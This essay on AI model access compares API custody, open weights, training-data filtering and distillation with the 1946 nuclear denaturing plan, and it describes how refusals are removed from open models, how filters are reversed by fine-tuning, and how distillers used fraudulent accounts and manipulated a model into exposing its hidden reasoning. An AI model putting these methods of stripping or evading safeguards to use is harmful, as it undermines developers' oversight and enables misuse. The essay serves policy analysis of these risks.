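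The simplest example did not involve an interface. In 2020 the AI company DeepMind used its AlphaFold 2 model to predict the structures of proteins linked to COVID-19, and gave biologists the predictions while keeping the model on its own computers. For Shevlane, the important point is that the model runs on hardware its users do not possess.

Structured access then needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model, for what, and how. A developer can build them into the software or into the procedure for getting access. To prevent people from using a language model for medical diagnosis, for example, a developer could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet customers and turn away those who want a diagnostic tool. Shevlane uses this example to show how procedures can replace engineering. But vetting works only as long as customers have to go through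 the developer, while a model trained without medical text will be bad at diagnosis no matter who holds it.

Controls on modification and reproduction stop people from getting round the use controls. If a developer publishes a model's weights, code and data, a user can retrain the model until it has an ability the developer left out, or repeat the training without the part that penalises unsafe behaviour. If the developer relied on vetting its users, someone else can offer the same model without vetting. Shevlane therefore argues that use controls should be backed by controls on modification and reproduction, starting by keeping the model and training code unpublished and securing them well against theft.

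Shevlane's own precedent comes from biology. Laboratories that print DNA to order have to screen the orders because a customer could use the product to make a biological weapon. As DNA printers become more common, scientists have called for manufacturers to build locks into them. A laboratory can refuse orders while it keeps its machine, but once it sells the machine it must rely on the lock to prevent misuse.

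Developers have tried to build such locks for models that run on the user's own hardware. One method encrypts the weights so that the model performs well only with a secret key. Another trains a smaller, simpler copy that is less suitable for fine-tuning. Some products, such as self-driving cars, may need this approach because they can't depend on a constant internet connection. But Shevlane calls structured access on local machines "an uphill struggle" because people have so much control over software on their own computers.

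Cloud services avoid most of this difficulty, because the provider can monitor customers, limit their requests and change the rules later. In 2021 OpenAI considered some uses of GPT-3 generally safe, such as picking keywords out of a passage. It banned others, such as spam, and judged others case by case, such as writing social media posts. A customer who wanted a mathematics tutor could put a few sample questions and answers before each user's question, including an example of the tutor declining to discuss politics. OpenAI could then check the text sent through the API to see whether the customer had kept to that purpose.

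The ability to withdraw access matters most when nobody can predict how people will use a technology. Shevlane connects this with the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects become apparent only once they are irreversible. A provider that still holds the model can narrow or end access after it learns of the harm.

### No sweet spot, and no denaturant

Shevlane argues that publishing most of a model and keeping back the dangerous part rarely works, and gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft.

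Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, trained models of GPT-2's design on 147 million conversation-like exchanges from Reddit. They filtered out exchanges containing words from a long blocklist and excluded many forums likely to contain offensive material. The chatbot could still give offensive replies or agree with unethical statements. The researchers published the weights but withheld the decoder, the code that turns the model's calculations into text by choosing one token after another.

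Shevlane did not consider withholding the decoder a solution. Users without a decoder get no text at all, while those who find a substitute online get everything the model can produce, including offensive text. A substitute was probably not hard to find, since DialoGPT followed GPT-2's design and OpenAI had published code for generating text from GPT-2 that February. Shevlane allows that people who take this trouble may be more responsible on average, but it is a very rough way of choosing users. Zhang and colleagues also ran an invitation-only website where people could talk to a version with controls on toxic replies. This was structured access, though not under that name, and it separated good replies from bad ones, which withholding the decoder could not do.

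The general argument rests on a difference between facts and instructions. A government can disclose how many nuclear warheads it has and keep other facts about them secret. But a weapon's blueprint or a piece of software is "how to" information with many applications, some good and some bad. Shevlane writes that "there exists no sweet spot" at which the user knows enough for only the good applications, because anyone with enough information to use the technology can also misuse it. The developer also can't take back what it has disclosed, or stop a recipient from passing it on.

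In the terms of the 1946 plan, which Shevlane does not discuss, this means that a model's information has no denaturant. The equivalent of a denaturant would leave a language model able to write a business letter but not a fraudulent one, no matter who held the weights. Shevlane points out that GPT-2's smaller versions were instead worse at almost everything, which makes them more like the small quantities of material that the consultants of 1946 were willing to exempt.

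One technique in Shevlane's survey closely resembles a denaturant. It adds extra weights that leave a model's performance unchanged unless someone alters them, in which case performance changes drastically. This might hinder fine-tuning, but it would not prevent harm that the model can already do, and the holder could still train a new model on its answers.

I think "no sweet spot" is too strong as a universal rule.

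Writing harmful letters takes the same skill as writing harmless ones, so nobody can remove a model's ability to write the harmful ones and keep the rest. But knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous is easier to separate from the rest of what a model knows, and a developer may be able to leave it out of the training. Shevlane mentions this possibility, but the only example given is the different sizes of GPT-2.

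### Four arrangements compared

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Many discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency and several discuss the Baruch Plan, but Hatz describes none that compares API access with leased or denatured fuel. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likens training a model to enriching uranium, but warns that releasing model weights has no obvious parallel in nuclear proliferation.

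Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, comes closest. Belfield imagines a project in which the United States and its allies train a model together. The project could offer the model to users through a central API, or send the weights to licensed organisations in each country, which would adapt the model and run their own APIs. Belfield compares sending the weights to shipping low-enriched uranium from a central plant to power stations. Inspectors would check that the licensees did not copy the weights or fine-tune dangerous abilities into them.

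That comparison makes the weights look safer than they are. Low-enriched uranium is denatured, so a power station's owner who turned hostile would still need an enrichment plant to make a bomb. A licensee who turned hostile would already have a working model, so Belfield's inspectors would have to provide all the protection that uranium-238 provides in the fuel.

None of these authors makes the following comparison, so they are not to blame for its faults.

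| Arrangement | Who possesses the dangerous thing? | What holds if the user turns hostile? | What holds if the provider loses control? | Can the provider withdraw access? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denatured fuel on lease | The user, in a weakened form | The denaturant, for perhaps one to three years if the user has no separation plant | The denaturant, in fuel already delivered | Partly: it can stop new supplies but can't force the fuel's return |
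| Power from an Authority-run reactor | The Authority | Full protection, since the user has only electricity | Little at the plant, though a seizure would warn other countries | Yes, by cutting the supply |
| Open weights | Everyone who downloads them | The cost of hardware, and gaps in what the model learned | The same, since the publisher has already given up control | No |
| API access | The provider | Refusals, filters, monitoring and the closing of accounts | The cost of hardware, and gaps in what the model learned | Yes, for one user or for all |

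API access is closer to selling power than to leasing fuel. The customer of an Authority-run reactor would have received electricity, and the customer of an API receives text. The provider keeps the fuel or the model weights in both cases, and can stop the supply without having to recover anything. A lease puts the material in the customer's building. The consultants accepted this only for denatured material, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* applies the rule even to small research reactors. By the same reasoning, a developer who has a dangerous model and no equivalent of a denaturant for it should keep the weights and sell only the model's outputs.

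The comparison with electricity has two limits. Nobody can make a bomb out of electricity, so the Authority would not have needed to inspect what it sold. A model's answer can do harm, for example as a fraudulent email or malicious code, so an API provider has to monitor the model's answers as well as protect the model. Buying electricity also doesn't teach customers how to build a reactor, but they can use a model's answers to train another model.

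The two kinds of custody also differ in what happens when they fail. The consultants could plan for the loss of a plant because they expected a warning and a delay. An AI provider can count on neither, because a thief may copy a model's weights unnoticed and soon have them running on rented machines. This makes the provider's custody more fragile than the Authority's.

### Whether refusals are a kind of denaturing

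As long as the provider keeps the weights, someone who uses a model only through an API may have no way to tell whether it lacks a dangerous ability or only refuses to use it. That user might reasonably say the model is already denatured, because it helps with homework and refuses to help with weapons, and so seems like a material that serves peaceful purposes and resists military ones.

The difference appears when someone else obtains the weights, because the new holder can leave out the filters and train away the refusals. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, describes a test of major models in which "abliterated" open models, those with their refusals removed, had almost no guardrails. Removing refusals used to take time and expertise, but Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that it has recently become far easier and more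 popular.

Denaturing and refusals both protect only to the extent that undoing them takes work, so a defender of the opposing reading could call refusals a weak denaturant. Denaturing was never permanent either, and it largely failed for plutonium. But reversing it requires an isotope separation plant, which is expensive and hard to hide, whereas removing refusals may take only a small set of training examples and some rented chips. The consultants wanted denaturing to give other people time to respond, and refusals don't do that if they can be removed so easily.

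A gap in what a model has learned is a better candidate for a denaturant. It stays in every copy until someone fills it, which takes suitable data, skill and computing power. Christ Church, Oxford, describes research on models that resist later malicious training, and AE Studio, which works with Anthropic, describes keeping dangerous knowledge in compartments that a developer can remove before release. If such methods work well enough, a model could have something like a denaturant, at least for some kinds of knowledge.

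### Who decides who gets access

Shevlane raises the obvious criticism of structured access, that custody gives the custodian power over everyone else. AI companies may make bad decisions about who should be able to do what, especially when they make money from selling access, and they may not be accountable to anyone for those decisions. OpenAI chose which uses of GPT-3 to allow, and it started its academic programme with a very small number of researchers while tens of thousands of people applied.

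Shevlane's first reply is that the company holding a model need not set the rules for access to it. A government or an independent body could set them, just as governments forbid shops to sell alcohol to children, and could require companies to let outside researchers study their models. Shevlane also suggests a central service that would host many developers' models and employ experts to make consistent decisions about access.

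The other reply is that publishing a model may not distribute power at all. Drawing on a distinction from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, Shevlane argues that someone who downloads a model gains the freedom to use it as they like, but no power over how other people use it. Open weights democratise AI in the sense that many people can use it, but they make it harder for people to decide together how society uses it, because nobody can enforce a common decision on all the copies. Shevlane adds that wide availability may help those who are already powerful. Anyone can own handcuffs, for example, but the police benefit most from them, and an employee with access to AI surveillance can't simply impose it on their boss.

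This is a good answer to the claim that open weights put everyone on an equal footing, but it leaves out the immunity that people value in them. In Hohfeld's scheme, an immunity protects a person from someone else's power to change their position. A person who holds a copy of a model has a practical immunity, since the developer can't take the copy away or change it. An API customer has no such protection. The developer's ability to withdraw access makes structured access safer, but it also makes customers dependent on the developer.

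Governments have noticed the same problem. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent, and concludes that countries without their own leading models will have to choose between dependency and weakness. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, observes that AI companies still set their access rules case by case, while decisions about who may use the strongest models are increasingly treated as national security matters rather than made through open politics. Government rules would address Shevlane's worry about companies, but they would not reassure customers in other countries.

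*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access may undermine the safety it is meant to protect, and looks to the International Atomic Energy Agency as a way to spread oversight beyond any single country. But its proposal still relies on someone being able to withhold a resource, because countries that seriously broke the rules could lose access to shared computing power.

To limit the power of any one party, the 1946 plan barred nations from owning the dangerous plants and stocks and had the Authority leave as much as it safely could to others. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* warns against "unnecessary concentration of functions in the Authority" and recommends leaving research and the production of tracers in national hands. Denaturing would help by letting countries run their own power reactors. Without a denaturant for AI, the provider of a dangerous model has no similarly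 safe version to hand over, so every new user has to depend on the provider.

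## Models whose weights are released: the LLaMA leak and filtered training data

In early 2023 Meta tried a form of release between an API and open publication. On 24 February it announced LLaMA, four language models with between 7 and 65 billion weights, and invited researchers in universities, governments, civil society and industry to apply for access. Meta approved applicants case by case and let them download the weights under a licence that allowed only non-commercial research. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights from a file-sharing network. Someone else then proposed adding the link to Meta's public page for the LLaMA code, giving saved bandwidth as the reason.

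Meta said some people had tried to get round its approval process, but that it still thought its approach balanced responsibility and openness. It went on approving researchers and asked websites to take down copies. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download, under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

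In the terms of the 1946 plan, Meta had leased out LLaMA without denaturing it. The licence bound the researchers who accepted it, and whoever leaked the files broke it, but the people who downloaded them from the file-sharing network had never agreed to it. Meta also couldn't detect the leak by checking for missing material, because every approved researcher still had a complete copy. Nothing slowed the new holders down, and within about a week of the leak a programmer had released software that ran the smallest version on a laptop.

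LLaMA was a weak model by today's standards, and no catastrophe followed its leak. The leak is therefore strong evidence about how well a licence restricts access, but very weak evidence about how dangerous a leak could be. Özcan and colleagues similarly warn that the absence of catastrophic misuse of open models so far is not evidence of safety.

### What the provider loses and the public gains

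Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a developer can do while it hosts a model:

- monitor use and notice unusual activity;
- limit how fast people use the model;
- investigate abuse and revoke access;
- update the safeguards;
- withdraw the model altogether.

The developer loses all of these powers over a copy someone has downloaded. Its safety tests are also much less useful, because they describe the model it published and not the versions other people make from it. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The developer may not find out how people use its model, because their requests no longer pass through its computers.

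Open weights also have real benefits. A hospital can run a model on its own machines, so patients' records never leave the building. People can adapt a model to a language that no large company serves well. Scientists can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, and outsiders can audit a model without asking its developer's permission. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model that let independent researchers do safety research on a system close to the best of its time. The economic benefits are harder to measure. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of them but point to rapid growth in open AI projects and a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America.

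Many of these benefits come from the loss of control that worries Toh and Jain, so better licences or more careful vetting can't restore that control without taking some of the benefits from users. To reduce the danger and keep the benefits, a developer would have to make the weights themselves safer, as denaturing was meant to do for reactor fuel.

### Training a model without dangerous biology

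The best-known attempt comes from EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, and the UK AI Security Institute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, after removing documents related to biological weapons from some of the training sets.

The researchers filtered the documents in two stages. A program first searched every document for terms that another model had extracted from 24,453 documents on weapons-related biology. More than 90 per cent contained too few of these terms to be flagged and were kept without further checks. A small language model then classified the flagged documents as ones to keep or remove. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every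 flagged document, which was 8 to 9 per cent of the total.

The researchers tested what the models had learned with questions about related but fairly harmless biology. A model could score 46 per cent on the standard multiple-choice test by always picking the longest of the four answers, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge.

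The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on weapons-related biology. The effect of filtering lasted through up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier safeguards had withstood. The researchers also tested circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training that disrupts a model's processing of a forbidden subject. Its effect quickly wore off even when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopaedia text, while the filtered models did not regain the knowledge.

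Filtering did not stop models from using the missing information when they were given a passage that contained it. Circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can search for the passage could read it themselves, in which case the model adds little. That seems right for a single fact, but it is less reassuring when a novice has found twenty papers and needs help understanding them.

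### How much the filter is worth

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens is not very much. Anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands, at little extra cost. They expect finding good text to train on to be harder, since the test questions and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to assemble.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone who already had suitable text could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter with less than $100 of computing. The paper's own experiments used models that learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins, as a language model learns from text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting how those proteins behave but hardly affected their performance on other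 proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for at most about $80, even in the largest model, with 3 billion weights. Most of those sequences are public, so the cost of collecting data would not have protected these models either.

The cost of reversal rose with the size of the model, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but a rough calculation suggests otherwise. At their prices, training Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion weights for each token, on 300 million tokens would cost about $600, or a few thousand dollars if it needed more text or ran less efficiently. That would stop few of the people who could run such a model.

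In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Many different sets of weights can give the same answers, just as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 both make 12, but some learn faster than others in further training. The researchers rewrote the weights of the strictly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model in such an equivalent form. After brief training on biology questions, the rewritten model answered 69.3 per cent of them correctly, against 68.9 per cent for the unfiltered model. They conclude that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured was an artefact of how the weights happened to be written.

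The results do not fully support that conclusion. On questions outside the training set, the rewritten model scored 54 per cent and the unfiltered one 60, so some of the gap may remain, although three runs are too few to be sure. Training also lasted only 293 steps, compared with 10,000 in the original study. But Rosati and colleagues also prove mathematically that a model that lacks information will not necessarily be slow to learn it. This makes sense, since a good chemist who has never read about explosives could learn about them quickly.

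Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, made filtering stronger by removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They tested this on medical knowledge, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing.

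Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used the removed documents. At regular intervals during training, they adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting them. With a model of about 1 billion weights, an attacker then needed 20 times as much medical text to restore the lost ability as with filtering alone. The 20-fold gain is impressive, but it brought the total to only 2.1 million tokens, about a hundredth of 1 per cent of what the model had read in training. (This can't be compared directly with the 300 million tokens of *Deep Ignorance*, because the two studies measured recovery differently.)

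### OpenAI's attack on its own open model

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous others could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with skilled staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but unable to train such a model from scratch. The researchers trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought its refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, with a web browser and data from experts, and another to be as good as possible at hacking, with 264 practice puzzles from security competitions.

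They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three Chinese open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Area | Against o3 | Against the open models | Remaining weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests, worse on the others, about equal on average in outside tests | Level or slightly ahead on most tests | Worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures |
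| Hacking | Worse or no better on every test | Not compared | Solved none of the simulated networks without hints |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model did not reach "High" in either area. The results contributed to the decision to publish.

This is a much better test than counting refusals, because it starts from what a hostile holder would do with the weights. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, which makes their case for releasing it somewhat stronger. Their case is weaker where it relies on comparison with models already available. As they acknowledge, a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single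 step looking large. The consultants of 1946 judged reactor fuel by whether it could be made into a bomb, and would not have accepted as a reason to release it that someone else already had something nearly as dangerous.

The result also dates from 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a newer closed model, Astra, had met the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. An open model with the same ability would fail the test that gpt-oss passed.

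OpenAI had also filtered the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. This seems to have made little difference, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same reduction. Halving those datasets still left a lot of biology in the training data, so the result does not necessarily contradict *Deep Ignorance*. Casper and colleagues think the two studies together suggest that the success of filtering depends on the details of how developers do it.

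### Why a skill is harder to remove than a fact

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge because a model gets such knowledge from a small share of its training documents. Filtering works less well for general tendencies. When earlier researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were not reliably harder to misuse, perhaps because a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request.

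A model needs more knowledge to find flaws in software than to be rude, but most of that knowledge is ordinary programming. It has to read code, work out what the code does, notice where this differs from what the programmer intended, and test its suspicion. Programmers do the same when they fix their own mistakes, and so do security staff trying to repair flaws before attackers find them. A developer could leave out documents about known attacks, but to remove the skill it would probably have to leave out so much code that few programmers would want the model.

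The hacking tests of gpt-oss support this view. The model mostly failed because it managed its time poorly, used tools clumsily and gave up too soon on promising ideas. It wasn't short of facts about hacking, and what it found on the web helped in only about 4 per cent of cases. A developer that trains the next model to persist longer and use tools better, even for peaceful reasons, will therefore probably make it a better hacker. A reactor running on denatured uranium has a similar drawback, since it makes plutonium while it generates power.

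Casper and colleagues list as an open problem how to filter out abilities that are both harmful and useful, such as hacking and defence against it. Judging by published experiments, the problem remains unsolved.

### Filtering by the standard of 1946

Filtering is nevertheless the nearest thing AI has to denaturing, and the plan of 1946 suggests three questions to ask about it.

| Alteration | Does it survive a capable holder? | How long does reversal take? | What peaceful use is lost? |
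| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uranium-238 mixed into uranium-235 | Yes, until the holder has a separation plant | Perhaps one to three years, or some months with a plant | Almost none in power reactors |
| Trained refusals | No | Very little time; Toh and Jain cite a case that cost under $200 | Little |
| Filtering out dangerous biology | Only until the holder has suitable text | Hours of computing, plus the time to collect the text | Little in other subjects, but much of the filtered subject itself |

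The time needed to collect the text is the least certain entry in the table and probably the most important. It might be long for a weapon that only a few specialists understand, and filtering would then cause a substantial delay. For viral proteins it is close to zero. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the most dangerous data as well as to models. This could work, but it would mean returning to custody, with the data under guard. Filtering also gives other people no warning that someone is undoing it, since nobody is likely to notice a few rented chips running overnight.

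Filtering training data can remove peaceful uses along with dangerous ones, which denaturing uranium hardly does. A power station does not need uranium that can explode, but a vaccine researcher needs to know about viruses. Filtering can also reduce a model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Rathi and Radford found that their filter for medicine slightly reduced what the model knew about biology.

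Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, offer a way to reduce this loss. They trained models with small added modules, each of which took in most of what the model learned about one subject, such as virology or nuclear physics. Deleting a module left a model much like one trained without that subject, and about as resistant to a small amount of fine-tuning. (They also built a module for cybersecurity, but it learned from research papers, so the experiment does not show that anyone can remove the skill of finding flaws.)

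A developer could use this method to publish a model without its virology module and offer the complete version to vetted laboratories through an API, much as the Authority would have leased out denatured fuel and kept the dangerous plants. The developer would still have to guard the module, which is easier to steal than a whole model because it is smaller. In one experiment, it had about 49 million weights in a model of 800 million.

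## Distillation: copying a model through its answers

Even a developer that guards its weights perfectly has to release the model's answers, and other developers can train on them. Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). It complicates the comparison between an API and the electricity that the Atomic Development Authority would have sold, because training on a model's answers can reproduce some of its ability, whereas buying electricity would not have given anyone plutonium.

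### How a student model learns from answers

Distillation is an ordinary technique, and AI companies use it on their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, gives the example of Gemini Flash, which Google distils from its larger Gemini models. (Toner runs a research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.)

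Google researchers developed the original method in 2015 for recognising images and speech, and it used more than the teacher's final answer. When the method is applied to language, the teacher assigns a probability, p, to every possible token before choosing one, and the student assigns its own probability, q. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce −Σ p log q, summed over all possible tokens, which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. An API customer usually sees only the token the teacher chose, so the sum becomes −log q for that token. The student then learns less from each answer, but anyone with an account can collect answers.

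A developer that distils a model through an API goes through roughly four steps:

1. choose a skill, such as programming, and collect thousands of tasks that need it;
2. send the tasks to the teacher and store its answers, along with any reasoning it shows;
3. throw out the bad answers, for example by running the code or checking the result;
4. fine-tune the student on the rest until it answers in a similar way.

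Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small project of this kind in November 2024. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, reports that they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model with 72 billion weights. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method was attractive because the answer to one expensive query could be used repeatedly.

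The teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes requests in which the Chinese developer DeepSeek had Claude, Anthropic's model, grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the well-graded ones more likely.

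A closer nuclear comparison would be an Authority that sold neutrons instead of electricity. A customer could make plutonium by exposing uranium to the neutrons, but it would have to supply the uranium and a plant to extract the plutonium. (The consultants of 1946 had a similar worry about power reactors, so they wanted no room in them for extra uranium.) A distiller likewise has to supply its own model, chips and staff. Toner points out that distillation works only as part of a longer training process, so nobody can use it to steal a model wholesale.

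### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported that outsiders were distilling their models. Google's case involved 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get round its defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Anthropic said three Chinese developers had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

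| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, vision, and the use of tools and computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of tools |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

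A later campaign was larger than these three combined. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic described the campaign in a letter to two US senators. According to the letter, operators linked to Alibaba held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

In July OpenAI found customers extracting its model's protected reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* uses this term for the record a model makes while working through a task, which the company withholds from the final answer. The operators manipulated the model into reproducing the record in a form they could read, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*,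 reports that OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By the time it stopped the campaign on 28 July, it had found 15,000 suspicious users. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but published no technical evidence for this.

Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation on 8 September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) says that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of how these companies develop AI. It also says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable was among Anthropic's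 latest models in June, and Moonshot published K3's weights in July. If the agencies are right, it took months at most for some of a leading closed model's ability to reach a file that anyone can download.

Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. Its list of the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, while GPT-5 came out that August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. Later updates to DeepSeek's models might explain some of the entries, but not a model released after mid-2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published. These mistakes are a reason not to rely on the advisory's details, but they don't clear the companies, because Anthropic's account doesn't depend on the advisory.

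China's commerce ministry replied the next day. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, a spokesperson called the accusation groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry had said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies.

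The ministry is right about the technique, which the agencies themselves call legitimate and useful. But its defence doesn't address the fraudulent accounts, or the terms under which OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competitors. Distilling a model whose developer has published the weights is also not quite the same as evading a ban on access to a closed one. Reuters reports that at private talks between the two governments in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as standard but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no concrete commitments.

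The practice seems to have continued. The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* names DeepSeek and Moonshot among the developers that turned to Astra after its release in early September. OpenAI had rated Astra "Critical" for hacking.

### What passes from teacher to student

Even the accusers say the copies are incomplete. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in an April memo that distillers cannot replicate the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He also warned in the memo that the resulting models appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Both can be true, because a distilled model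 can do well on the tasks its developer chose to distil and worse on the rest.

If Claude's 28.8 million answers to Alibaba averaged a thousand tokens each, they would total about 29 billion tokens. Toner puts the training data of leading models at several trillion words, so the answers would make up about 1 per cent of a collection that size, or less. But they could matter far more than their share suggests. A model picks up most of its general knowledge from the bulk of the text, while a much smaller amount of carefully chosen material can teach it to solve problems in steps or use tools. At the $15 per million tokens that Moonshot charges for K3's answers, 29 billion tokens would cost about $430,000. Claude's prices are different, but the total would still be tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to develop a leading model.

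Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the provider's safeguards. A distiller that wants programming skill sends programming tasks, which should not trigger refusals from the teacher. The student improves at programming in general, and its own developer decides what it will refuse and whether anyone monitors its use. The student cannot learn the provider's filters and account checks, because they aren't part of the answers.

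A gap in the teacher's knowledge should carry over to the student more reliably than a tendency to refuse. If a developer has kept dangerous virology out of a model's training data, the model can't reveal that knowledge in its answers, however cleverly a customer asks. Filtering the data therefore gives some protection against distillation, unless the student can learn the same thing from other text.

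AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), another Reuters story, reviewed more than 80 papers and patents and found that Chinese military researchers had trained domestic systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. A provider can keep an army off its computers by refusing to sell to it, but the answers it sells to others may still end up in the army's training data.

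### The main cause of China's progress, or one of several

American officials and people close to the Chinese developers disagree about how much distillation explains the progress of Chinese models. In the November story carried by AsiaOne, a US official said Washington saw industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

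Toner had taken a similar view in April. She told the senators that there was strong evidence of distillation, but that public information did not show how much it helped. She said it was unlikely to be the main factor. Chinese researchers are inventive themselves, and companies also lose secrets through hackers and employees who change jobs.

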